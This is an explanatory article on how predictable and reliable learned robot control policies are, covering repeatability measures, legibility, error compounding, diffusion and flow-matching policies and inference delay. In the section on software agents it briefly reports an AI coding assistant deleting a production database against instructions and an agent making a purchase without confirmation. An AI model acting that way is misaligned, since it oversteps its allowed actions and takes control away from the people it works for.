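# Predictability and reliability requirements for learned robot control policies

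## What is a learned control policy, and what do "predictable" and "reliable" mean for it?

A learned control policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that maps what a robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes an instruction in words) to the robot's next motions. Engineers train the network rather than program its behaviour step by step. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs resemble a human operator's demonstrations or score highly on the task. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) credits the most compelling results in general-purpose robot manipulation to policies that learned from demonstrations on a large scale. Whether such policies are fit for use outside the laboratory depends on how predictable and reliable they are, but people use those two words for at least five different properties.

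### The stored path and what replaces it

A conventional industrial arm follows a path that somebody stored in advance. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, described the usual method as teach-and-repeat: an operator keys the robot through its task with a handheld control box, the teach pendant, and the robot then repeats the steps. While it runs, sensors track the position and velocity of each joint, and the controller compares these readings with what OSHA calls the "pretaught information" in the robot's memory. In the simplest textbook version, the controller computes the error $e(t) = q_d(t) - q(t)$ between the stored joint angle $q_d$ and the measured angle $q$, and commands a motor torque

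$$u = K_p\, e + K_d\, \dot{e},$$

which pulls the joint back towards the path much as a spring with a damper would. This happens hundreds or thousands of times a second.

The feedback here corrects the arm's deviations from the path but does not change the path itself. If someone moves the workpiece three centimetres, the arm still goes to the workpiece's old position, unless the programmer added a sensor to detect the change. This is a nuisance in production, but because the path is fixed, an inspector can work out where the arm will go before anyone switches it on.

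A learned policy takes the place of $q_d(t)$. At each step the robot's software passes the current observation $o_t$ to the network and gets back an action,

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and the action is typically a target for the joints or the hand. The sign "$\sim$" allows for networks that draw their output at random, as diffusion policies do. The feedback controller usually stays where it was, underneath, and drives the motors to whatever target arrives. So the novelty is confined to one place, but it is an important place: the path no longer exists before the robot runs. Each action moves the arm, which changes the camera image, which changes the next action. Researchers call one complete run, from start to success or failure, a rollout, and the path is something they can only read off afterwards.

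Some systems use a learned network for only part of the control task. At the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, according to a 2025 NPR report carried by GBH, the network only picks where to grip a parcel, and more conventional code then moves the arm there. This design keeps most of the path open to inspection but gives up some flexibility. Ken Goldberg, the company's co-founder, joked that the system couldn't handle a pile of clothes.

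Training mostly takes one of two forms. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy a person's demonstrations of a task. In the same GBH report, the Stanford student Moo Jin Kim uses joysticks to steer a two-armed robot through a task "like 50 times or 100 times", after which the robot can do it alone. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of $\ell(\pi_\theta(o_i), a_i)$ small over all recorded moments $i$, where $a_i$ is what the operator did on seeing $o_i$ and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The sum covers only situations the operator encountered.

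In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward instead, the policy tries different actions, and training shifts it towards those that led to more total reward. Trial and error is slow on real hardware and tends to break it, so designers do much of the training in simulation. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told the reporter that three hours of simulation can yield 100 days' worth of data. Researchers in Switzerland trained a racing drone this way, and it beat a skilled human pilot on an indoor course at least part of the time. Wind, rain or sunlight, which the simulator did not include, could throw it off course.

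A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into a perception module, a "brain" and an action module, and reports that designers increasingly use a network pretrained on internet images and text as the brain. Some models divide each motion into discrete bins and predict the next bin, as a chatbot predicts the next word. Others generate continuous motions directly.

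These networks can be big. According to GBH, the one that the company Physical Intelligence used for folding laundry did not fit on the robot, so a workstation in the apartment computed the actions and sent them over. The delay this causes is one reason for action chunking, in which the network outputs a short sequence of future actions at once and the robot executes part of it before its software queries the network again. Xu and colleagues find that chunking improves both stability and throughput. But it also limits how quickly the policy can react. If a chunk holds 50 actions and the robot performs 50 a second, executing half the chunk before the next query, the policy cannot adjust the motion to new camera images for half a second. The joint controllers keep running during that time, but they only track targets.

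### Determinism and repeatability

Determinism means that identical inputs always give identical outputs. An engineer can easily test for it by feeding one saved observation to the network a thousand times and comparing the outputs bit for bit. This test doesn't show how the network responds to slightly different inputs. A robot with a camera never gets the same input twice, because no two images have the same sensor noise. Determinism is mainly useful for debugging, because it lets an engineer replay the recording of a failure and get the same failure.

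Repeatability is a matter of degree, and a physical one: how closely the robot's motions agree when it repeats the same task. The established measure comes from ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), better known by its number, ISO 9283, which ISO put under periodical review in January 2026 and has not replaced. The robot carries its full rated load at full speed, in a room held within two degrees of a set temperature, normally 20 °C, and visits five points inside a cube. Hexagon's *ISO 9283 Summary*, a set of slides from a maker of measuring equipment, gives the number of visits as 30 and the formula as

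$$RP = \bar{l} + 3\,S_l .$$

Here $l_j$ is the distance of the $j$-th attained position from the average of all the attained positions, $\bar{l}$ is the mean of these distances, and $S_l$ is their standard deviation. *Measurement of industrial robot pose repeatability* (Kuric, Tlach and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as the radius of a sphere around the average position. The formula does not include the position the programmer commanded. The distance between that position and the average is a separate quantity, called accuracy, so an arm that always stops exactly one millimetre short still has excellent repeatability.

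Manufacturers typically specify a repeatability between 0.010 and 0.100 mm, according to Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots* (2014), in which the roboticist Ilian Bonev tested two small arms. He sent each arm repeatedly to three reference spheres about 300 mm apart, first in clockwise and then in counter-clockwise order, whereas the standard calls for positions spread over a large cube. A FANUC arm averaged 0.020 mm, as specified, but reached 0.040 mm in some orientations of the hand. An ABB arm averaged 0.013 mm against a specified 0.010 mm. Kuric and colleagues got between 0.009 and 0.016 mm for the same FANUC model, but they measured one axis at a time and at half speed, so the results are hard to compare directly.

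A learned policy has no commanded pose to revisit, so the ISO standard's measure for whole paths fits it better. An engineer slices the paths from ten runs with a series of planes, computes $\bar{l} + 3S_l$ in each plane around the average path, and takes the largest value as the radius of a tube. The same calculation works for a policy's rollouts. The test conditions are harder to carry over. ISO fixes the temperature, load and speed to isolate the mechanics. With a learned policy, most of the interesting variation comes from things like the light or the exact position of the object, so a test that holds these constant mostly measures the arm.

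### Predictability to people

For someone working next to a robot, being able to tell what it is about to do matters more than precision to hundredths of a millimetre. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that this involves two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

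Suppose a robot has to take a green object that stands beside a red one. If its hand reaches straight for the green object, the motion is predictable, but at first an observer can't tell which object it is heading for. Swinging the hand wide, away from the red object, reveals the goal early, but few people would have expected that detour. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this difference to handwriting: people make an effort to write legibly for others, and their friends rightly expect a diary to look different.

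Their way of scoring the two starts from a cost $C[\xi]$ for each path $\xi$, for example its length, on the theory that observers expect a robot to be efficient. The predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so the cheapest path is the most predictable. For legibility they model the observer as doing Bayesian inference over the possible goals $G$, having seen the path so far:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{\text{so far}}) \propto P(\xi_{\text{so far}} \mid G)\,P(G).$$

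The earlier the true goal ranks first, the more legible the motion. Instead of using the model, one can also stop a video of the robot at various moments and ask viewers to name the goal or sketch the rest of the path. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, some unpredictability was often necessary to convey intent, but past a threshold it confused people and lowered their confidence in what the robot was doing.

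Dragan and Srinivasa call knowing $C$ a key challenge, and learned policies make it harder. A motion planner at least minimises a cost that somebody wrote down. A policy trained to imitate people may well inherit motions that people find natural, but learning by trial and error in a simulator doesn't particularly favour such motions.

Engineers need predictability too. They want to state a limit beforehand, such as "the hand stays inside this volume and below this speed", and have the robot stay within it. The natural measure is the share of rollouts that stay within the limit, preferably under conditions that someone else chose. Engineers only need to predict the bounds of the motion, not the exact motion.

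### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that the robot does what is required, per attempt or per hour, under stated conditions. Agia contrasts it with capability. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the policy can do it, but not how often it does. Measuring reliability means running many rollouts and counting the successes. The unit matters because a policy that succeeds in 99% of its attempts still fails about six times an hour if it makes 600 attempts an hour. The stated conditions matter at least as much, since the Swiss drone's reliability in the sun was quite different from its reliability indoors.

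Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. It depends on the whole machine and its surroundings, so it can't be judged from the policy alone. The same network making the same mistakes is much more dangerous on a steel arm beside a person than on a one-kilogram plastic arm. The relevant measure is the number of dangerous events per hour of operation, weighted by severity. Standards also quantify the rate of dangerous failures for a machine's safety functions, which are the parts that provide protection, such as a protective stop.

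### Two robots

Two hypothetical robot arms each pick up a mug from a table where a person is also working. Robot A is deterministic. It approaches the mug from the right under the usual light, but a slight change in lighting, such as a cloud passing the window, makes it approach from the left, along a path 300 mm away. Robot B samples its motions at random, so no two rollouts are alike, but every point on the arm, including the elbow, always stays within its own tube 5 mm wide.

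A is deterministic, but B is not. A is also much more repeatable under steady light. It might achieve the 0.02 mm repeatability of a good industrial arm, while B strays up to 2.5 mm from its centre line, over a hundred times as far.

Suppose instead that the light varies between runs. If five of A's ten test runs go right and five go left, the average path runs down the middle, where the arm never goes. Every real path lies 150 mm from that average, so the path measure comes out at about 150 mm. If only one of the ten runs goes left, the measure rises to about 280 mm, because the formula gives outliers heavy weight. But if each run has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the unusual light, about a third of ten-run tests will contain no switch, and the engineer will record 0.02 mm. B's figure barely changes in any of these cases.

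B is easier to make safe than A, even if A succeeds 99 times in 100 and B only 95. An engineer can draw B's tube on the floor plan, add a margin for stopping distance, and either keep people out of that volume or have the arm stop when someone reaches in. For A, the engineer has to guard both sides, and still can't rule out a third way of reaching for the mug, which a patterned tablecloth might trigger. Fixing B's random numbers in advance would make B deterministic too, but would make the person at the table hardly any safer.

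The example assumes that B never leaves its tube. Someone has to prove this or add a mechanism that enforces it, because a finite number of rollouts that stay in the tube is not enough. Staying in the tube also does not protect the person if the tube runs through where they sit or if the arm moves along it too fast.

Task success is a separate matter, and even a high success rate does not measure safety. If B closes its gripper beside the mug, lifts nothing and stops, it has failed without harming anyone. A, after the cloud, might take the mug cleanly from the left but drive its elbow into the person's forearm on the way, and the test log would still record a success because the mug arrived where it should.

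## Why is less variation acceptable in a robot than in a text or image generator?

A user who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem twice has no reason to object to getting two different poems, but a person sitting at a table may have reason to object if a robot arm takes two different routes to the same mug. The usual explanation is that a robot acts on the physical world. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) distinguishes virtual agency, where a model produces text, images or music and the harm is generally not physical, from physical agency, where an error can damage property or injure people. This explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't settle how much variation to accept in a robot in a locked cage, or in a program that deletes a company's records.

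The view that less variation is acceptable in a robot than in a text or image generator rests on four claims, some stronger than others. A generator has more good outputs to choose from, its user can look at an output and discard it, the effects of its bad outputs are easier to undo, and a robot produces far more outputs that nobody checks.

### Good outputs and the sampling temperature

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 real queries, classing 26,070 (about 70%) as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The sample included only short English queries, so the share may differ elsewhere. Users also make use of the variety in outputs. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026) routinely sampled five to ten outputs to see the range, and those who worked on creative writing wanted to offer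 several directions for a story.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the network computes a probability $Q(x)$ for every possible token $x$, and the software draws one at random. Before the draw, it can reshape the probabilities with a number $t$, the sampling temperature. The formula, as in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), is

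$$Q^{t}(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{x'} Q(x')^{1/t}} .$$

Suppose the text so far is "Time is a", and the network gives "river" a probability of 60%, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%. At $t = 1$ these probabilities are unchanged. At $t = 2$ they become about 47%, 33% and 19%, and at $t = 0.5$ about 78%, 20% and 2%. As $t$ approaches zero, the software picks "river" every time. Diffusion image generators instead get their variety from the random noise they start with and refine into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture.

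In practice, temperature gives less control than the formula suggests. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1, the answers formed just two visible clusters, a large one around rivers and a small one around weavers. All twenty frontier models tested for *NoveltyBench* (2025) also gave too little variety. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, ran each task five times, and still got different outcomes, which they attributed to factors such as rounding errors and server load. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

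A high temperature also reduces accuracy when only one answer is right. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss in mathematical reasoning to wrong tokens at certain sensitive positions. A different token elsewhere in the text does little harm.

As with text and images, many robot motions are equally good, and variation among them is not a fault. The claim that generators have more good outputs is therefore only partly true. A robot hand can take any number of paths through free space towards a shirt, but it has little room for error when getting the collar over the hanger. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to hang shirts and close food containers. They point out in *RaC* that such tasks have a broad set of valid starting states and a narrow set of valid end states.

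If one good motion passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a blend of the two may hit the obstacle. Two motions can also be equally good for the task but not equally safe for a person nearby, who may have learned to keep an arm clear of the usual route.

### Who looks at the output first

Whether variation helps or hurts depends largely on whether anyone can choose among the outputs. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies a common test in which a model answers the same question $K$ times and passes if at least one answer is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of passing is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.6$ and five answers, this is 99%. But if all five answers take effect, all five need to be right, and the chance of that is $p^K$, or 8%. A model that always repeated its first answer, and was right on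 60% of questions, would score 60% on both measures, so variation raises the first score and lowers the second.

The 99% figure depends on having someone who can recognise the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues think AI coding assistants spread despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer approves each suggestion before it takes effect, so a bad one is merely annoying. They would accept an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks as an assistant but not as an autonomous system. Reviewers can still miss errors, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects.

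This kind of review is close to impossible for a learned robot policy. Hu and colleagues' robot computes a new action chunk every half second. A person approving each one would have to make 7,200 decisions an hour, and the arm would have to wait for every decision. According to Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, many robotic applications need a response within 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is too short for a person to judge a proposed motion. An inspector can approve a conventional arm's path beforehand, but a learned policy computes a new path in each run.

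People can still supervise the robot while it moves. In Hu and colleagues' work, operators watched the robot and pressed a button to take control when a failure seemed close. Their interventions also provided new training data. But this supervision requires a person's full attention, and the operator can only interrupt a bad motion, not discard it before it starts.

### What can be undone

The claim about reversibility is weaker than it looks because, although someone can delete a bad paragraph, software also has effects outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues write that a test database can be reset, but "a sent message stays sent". Trying again can make things worse, for example by charging a customer twice. Wang and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which an agent repeated an action after receiving no confirmation, duplicating its effect in 53% of trials.

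However, robots can correct many of their mistakes. If the spatula misses the burger, the robot can move back and scoop again. Hu and colleagues trained their policy to do this by having operators first return the robot to a familiar state and then finish the subtask. In the evaluation, a trial ended only when the robot failed in a way it could not recover from.

A robot can move its arm back after a mistake, but that does not repair a broken mug or heal a bruised wrist. Repeated attempts can also do harm. In one simulated assembly run, a policy that had learned only from full demonstrations kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success.

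A robot's mistakes can also be harder to remove than a language model's. Tests in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) suggest that language models make more errors when their context, the text they work from, contains their own earlier errors. Performance improved when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. This remedy is easy to apply, though it suits only tasks that don't depend on older turns. A robot's developer can't do the same with a glass the robot has knocked over, because the glass stays on the table, and in the camera image, until someone picks it up.

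### Errors per day and per task

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, give a simple calculation. If a robot acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$$

mistakes a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is one about every five minutes. They add that this could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

The important number is how many outputs take effect unchecked, not how many are produced. A popular chatbot produces far more than 10,000 answers a day, but they go to a great many users, each of whom reads a few. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, though most of the hundred might be grasps that close on air and waste a few seconds each.

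Within one long task, errors multiply. If a task has 50 steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60%. At 69 steps the figure falls below one half, as Wang and colleagues note. To complete the 50-step task 99% of the time, a robot would need about 99.98% per step, or one failure in roughly 5,000 steps.

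Independence between steps is a strong assumption, and the actual success rate can be higher or lower than it predicts. Suppose each of 50 steps fails in 1% of runs. If all the failures occur in the same runs, perhaps because of bad lighting, then 99% of runs contain no failure. If no two failures occur in the same run, only 50% of runs are free of failures. The same per-step reliability is compatible with any success rate between these two.

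The formula also treats the first failed step as the end of the task, but a robot may be able to retry. If the attempts are independent, the chance of never succeeding at a subtask after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially, as Hu and colleagues point out. If the robot can recover from half of its failures and retries those as often as needed, the 50-step task succeeds about 78% of the time instead of 60%. More retries won't raise this figure because the remaining failures can't be undone. If the robot could recover from every failure, it would eventually finish the task every time, though it would take longer.

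How soon the robot recovers matters as well. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, intended for software agents, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a system can reach the same reliability by making fewer errors or by correcting them sooner.

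Whether real robots recover this well depends on their training. Hu and colleagues looked at a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used set of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also says that ordinary demonstrations rarely include the states in which a robot needs to recover. An early slip may then make later ones more likely (researchers call this compounding error), so the true figure can be below 60%.

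### Demanding text and forgiving robots

Some text tolerates very little variation. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a language model's output is good or bad depends on the purpose of the task, and a single question can have several purposes. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should hear about a range of treatments, but every answer should give the same facts about drug interactions, and none should suggest a dangerous dose.

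Differences in wording alone can also matter when a text generator is used in law, medicine or academic writing. Karl Werder's *The Challenge of Consistency in Generative AI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives one example, in which a user repeatedly asks a chatbot called ScholarGPT to define "stressor". The definition changes from a stimulus, event or condition to a demand, event or circumstance, and then to anything that causes stress. Two researchers who adopted different definitions could end up studying different things.

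Software agents that act without review are even closer to the robot's situation. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also imagine an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. No one gets hurt, but the airline treats customers in identical circumstances differently and may be liable.

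Some robots, however, can vary a good deal without serious consequences. If an arm sorts plastic bottle caps inside a fence, and its power cuts off whenever someone opens the gate, missing one cap in twenty only wastes time. Limits on force and speed can provide similar protection without the fence, at least for some kinds of contact.

A rough formula covers all these cases. Suppose a system produces $n$ outputs a day, a share $p$ of them is bad, and reviewers stop a share $r$ of the bad ones in time. Let $c$ be the average harm from each bad output that gets through, after people have repaired what they can. The expected harm per day is then

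$$H = n\,p\,(1-r)\,c .$$

An illustrator who generates 200 images and discards 198 has a $p$ of 99%, but $r$ is practically 1, so $H$ is close to zero. For a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 1% of them wrong, $r$ is zero. If one mistake in a thousand injures someone, the robot will cause an injury every ten days on average. Its developers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.003% to reduce this to one injury in ten years by improving the policy alone. A fence could achieve the same reduction without any change to the policy, because it lowers $c$ by preventing nearly all the injuries.

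An average like $H$ can hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint. The same caution applies to $c$ when one possible outcome is a death.

Variation affects the formula mainly through $p$, and only when it produces bad outputs. If a robot moves differently every time but never leaves a safe volume, the variation adds no harm. The formula has no term for whether the output is words or motion, but the difference matters indirectly. A robot near people usually moves too fast for anyone to review its actions, and people can't undo an injury the way they can restore a file from a backup.

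## Where does the variation in a policy's behaviour come from, and why does it grow?

Some of the variation in a policy's behaviour is deliberate, because the software draws random numbers and computes the motion from them. The rest comes from the computer, the sensors and the objects the robot touches, none of which behave exactly the same way twice. Most of these differences are tiny at first, but they grow if the policy and the robot together amplify them instead of damping them.

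### Turning noise into an action chunk

Suppose people demonstrate how to move a robot's hand past an obstacle, and half of them pass 0.3 m to the left of its centre and half 0.3 m to the right. A network trained on squared error looks for the sideways position $x$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 (x+0.3)^2 + \tfrac12 (x-0.3)^2 = x^2 + 0.09 .$$

The average error is lowest at $x=0$, the middle of the obstacle, where it is 0.09. Either demonstrated path has an average error of 0.18, so training produces a policy that steers into the obstacle. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. If 70% of the demonstrators go right, the network's output moves to 0.12 m right of centre, and the robot still hits any obstacle more than 0.24 m wide.

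Researchers call each distinct good option a mode. A sampling policy picks one mode at random instead of averaging them. A model that divides motion into bins can draw a bin the way a chatbot draws a token. Policies with continuous outputs need another method, and *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses one from image generators.

During training, the software takes a demonstrated action chunk $A$, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to every number in it, and trains the network to predict the noise from the corrupted chunk and the robot's observation $O$. To produce a motion, it starts with pure noise $A^K$ and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of $K$ steps:

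$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the step size, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. For their real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 steps but generated each chunk with only 10, which took 0.1 seconds.

Flow matching, the method behind several commercial policies, replaces the noise prediction with a velocity. The training software draws a noise sample $z$ and a demonstrated action $a$, picks a random point $x = \tau a + (1-\tau) z$ on the straight line between them, and trains the network to output the direction $a - z$. At run time, as Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) describe in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, the software follows the learned velocity $v$ from noise to action in $n$ steps:

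$$A^{\tau + 1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\, v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau).$$

This procedure uses no randomness after the initial draw, so the same noise and the same observation give the same chunk, apart from rounding.

The obstacle example shows why the policy needs several steps. If we rescale the positions so that left is $-1$ and right is $+1$, their average is zero. At $\tau = 0$ the noise carries no information about the side, so the best velocity points from $z$ to that average, and a policy that took one full step would hit the obstacle. With ten steps and a perfectly trained network, a sample that starts at $z = 0.5$ drifts inwards to 0.35, then turns round and ends at $+1$, while one that starts at $-0.5$ ends at $-1$. The sign of the noise determines the side, but only because the network separates the two options in the later steps.

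### How much variety survives training

Real networks often fail to make this separation. Chi and colleagues reported that their policy learned to approach a T-shaped block equally often from the left and the right, and kept to one side within each rollout. More recent tests on the same task, Push-T, contradict the equal split. For *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained ten diffusion policies on balanced data, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each batch. Each policy favoured one direction, taking it in 97.6% of rollouts on average, and eight never took the other direction in 50 rollouts.

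The favoured direction differed between the policies, although they were trained on the same data and only the random seed changed. The choice of direction was therefore still random, but it happened during training instead of in each rollout. Someone who works beside the robot may see it turn the block clockwise for months and then, after a routine retraining, always turn it anticlockwise.

Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to averaging in the early steps. When they replaced the network with an exact formula computed from the demonstrations, the same sampling procedure produced both directions about equally often. At the noise level where the two directions begin to separate, the trained network's response to the difference between them was only 5.6% as strong as the formula's. A small bias from training was then enough to send nearly every sample in the same direction.

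A collapsed policy is easier to predict than one that uses both sides, but it can no longer take the other side if something blocks the usual one. It is less clear how often a robot needs such alternatives during a task. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that a robot needs several options at certain decision points and only one for the rest of the task.

Random sampling may also matter less to success than researchers have assumed. The usual account, repeated in *Hyper-DP3* (2026), is that ordinary imitation averages between different ways of doing a task and that diffusion policies solve this. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested that account in *Much Ado About Noising* by giving squared-error policies the same network designs as flow-matching policies. Across 28 common benchmarks, the flow-matching policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demanded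 high precision.

They also ran trained flow-matching policies with random noise, with the noise fixed at zero, and with the average of 64 sampled actions. On Push-T the success rates were 97%, 97% and 95%. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a stand, they were 80%, 78% and 76%. If these policies had been choosing between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, averaging the actions would have steered the robot into it.

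The averaging problem arises when the training data contain several modes and the policy has kept them. Black and colleagues built a simulated benchmark of throwing, catching and balancing tasks, with demonstrations from six separately trained experts per environment. Averaging overlapping chunks performed poorly on these tasks, even without delay. An engineer can easily check whether a particular robot's policy has this problem by sampling it many times from one saved observation and comparing the results.

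### Switching sides between chunks

A policy that does keep both modes can switch between them partway through a movement. It generates each chunk of actions from fresh noise, so one chunk may pass the obstacle on the left and the next on the right. If the hand is 0.2 m left of centre when a new chunk starts 0.2 m right of centre, the target jumps 0.4 m. At 50 actions a second, the hand would have to move at 20 m/s to follow that jump, far faster than an ordinary robot arm can move, and the joint controllers apply as much torque as their limits allow.

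If the policy chose left or right afresh for each chunk, with equal probability, it would stay on one side for four chunks in a row only one time in eight. In practice, once the hand has moved left, the new camera image shows it there, which usually makes the policy more likely to choose left again. The risk of switching sides is greatest early on, while the hand is still near the middle. Executing more of each chunk before computing the next gives the policy fewer chances to switch, but makes the robot slower to react.

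*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that the old and new chunks can both be valid continuations of the same past, while the jump between them produces jerky motion or motion unlike anything in the training data. Blending the chunks can also fail, because if one passes to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right, their average can lead straight into it. When Black and colleagues added 100 ms of delay in tests on a real two-armed robot, averaging overlapping chunks caused such strong oscillations that the robot's protective stop triggered. The stop worked as a safety function, but the robot couldn't do the task. Better methods for joining chunks exist, including the one that Black and colleagues proposed.

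### Inference delay

The inference delay is the time from taking a camera image to finishing the action chunk computed from it. Black and colleagues count it in control steps, $d = \lfloor \delta/\Delta t \rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the computing time and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. They cite 321 ms for a version of the 7-billion-parameter model OpenVLA that its developers had optimised for speed. At 50 steps a second, that is 16 steps, during which a person's hand moving at 1 m/s travels 32 cm.

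Engineers can allow for a constant delay because it makes the robot late by the same amount every time. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) reports a computing time of about 170 ms, or six control steps, that usually stayed within one step of its normal value on the same hardware. In their experiments, the researchers added idle time so that every delay was exactly eight steps. Network delays are less regular. Black and colleagues cite 13 ms for a wired connection in perfect conditions and expect that delays in realistic conditions could easily exceed 20 ms.

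When the delay increases by one step, the robot switches to the new chunk one step later and from a slightly different position, so two runs with the same random numbers can still diverge. Stopping the robot until the next chunk is ready avoids stale actions but introduces pauses that weren't in the demonstrations. Black and colleagues compared pausing with computing the next chunk while the robot moves, on six real-world tasks. The pausing robot took longer to finish even after they subtracted the pauses, which suggests that it made more mistakes.

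### Numerical differences between identical computations

A computer rounds every intermediate result, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, but $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many processing units, and the order in which it combines the parts can depend on the hardware, the software version, the number of requests it handles together, or which unit finishes first. A network that performs billions of additions may therefore give slightly different outputs for identical inputs.

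With continuous outputs, the difference due to rounding is usually far smaller than the arm's mechanical repeatability. But if a model picks the most probable bin and two bins are almost tied, a change in the last decimal place can change which one it picks. The robot moves slightly differently if those bins stand for neighbouring positions, but takes a different route if they stand for left and right.

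Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, measured how much a model's actions vary when its input stays the same. They ran three vision-language-action models on four simulated tasks, such as picking up an object or putting it into a container, with 500 random scenes per task. In each run, they gave identical inputs to several copies of the model and compared the actions. The copies agreed exactly in six of the twelve combinations of model and task. OpenVLA, which picks actions from discrete bins, gave identical outputs on all four tasks, while π0, which uses flow matching and draws fresh noise, varied on all four.

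Despite its perfect agreement, OpenVLA succeeded in only 1.2% to 13.8% of the scenes, while π0 succeeded in 12.0% to 32.2%.

Two engineers also watched videos of all 908 successful runs and rated how well the robot performed, with a third engineer settling disagreements. They rated 404 runs as high quality and 307 as low quality, typically because the robot dropped the object repeatedly or needed several attempts. On the picking task, π0 succeeded 161 times and the third model, SpatialVLA, 191 times, but the engineers rated only 51 of π0's successes as high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's.

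Valle and colleagues then looked for measurements that could predict these ratings. The variation between copies was a poor one, and they advise against using it. Jerkiness within a single run did better. One of their measures takes the actions at three successive moments and computes

$$|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}|,$$

which is zero when the commands change at a steady rate and large when they speed up, slow down or reverse. In eight of the twelve combinations it had a moderate or strong correlation with poor ratings. For π0 on the picking task the correlation was 0.83, against 0.36 for the variation between copies. The tests ran in simulation, and some combinations had fewer than ten successes, so the exact figures may not carry over to real robots.

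### Sensors, contact and friction

Noise in the cameras and joint sensors changes the input a little at every step. Most of this noise has little effect, because the network combines thousands of pixels and the errors partly cancel. But when an observation is close to the boundary between two actions, a small change in the input can change which action the policy chooses.

Even without random numbers, any policy that passes an obstacle on either side has a boundary between the starting positions from which it goes left and those from which it goes right. Suppose it goes left when the hand starts on the left and right when it starts on the right. As the starting position moves gradually from left to right, the target has to change from $-0.3$ m to $+0.3$ m. The target either passes through zero, so that the hand heads for the obstacle from some starting positions, or jumps from one side to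 the other. If the whole change happens within 1 mm of starting position, the policy magnifies small differences there by a factor of 600.

Contact with objects can have a similar effect, independently of the network. When a finger pushes a box slightly off-centre, the direction the box turns depends on which side of the centre the finger pushes. Friction adds thresholds. A block that weighs 4 newtons, on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3, stays still until the sideways push reaches 1.2 newtons, so increasing the push from 1.1 to 1.3 newtons makes it slide. A little dust or moisture can shift the threshold by more than that 0.2-newton difference.

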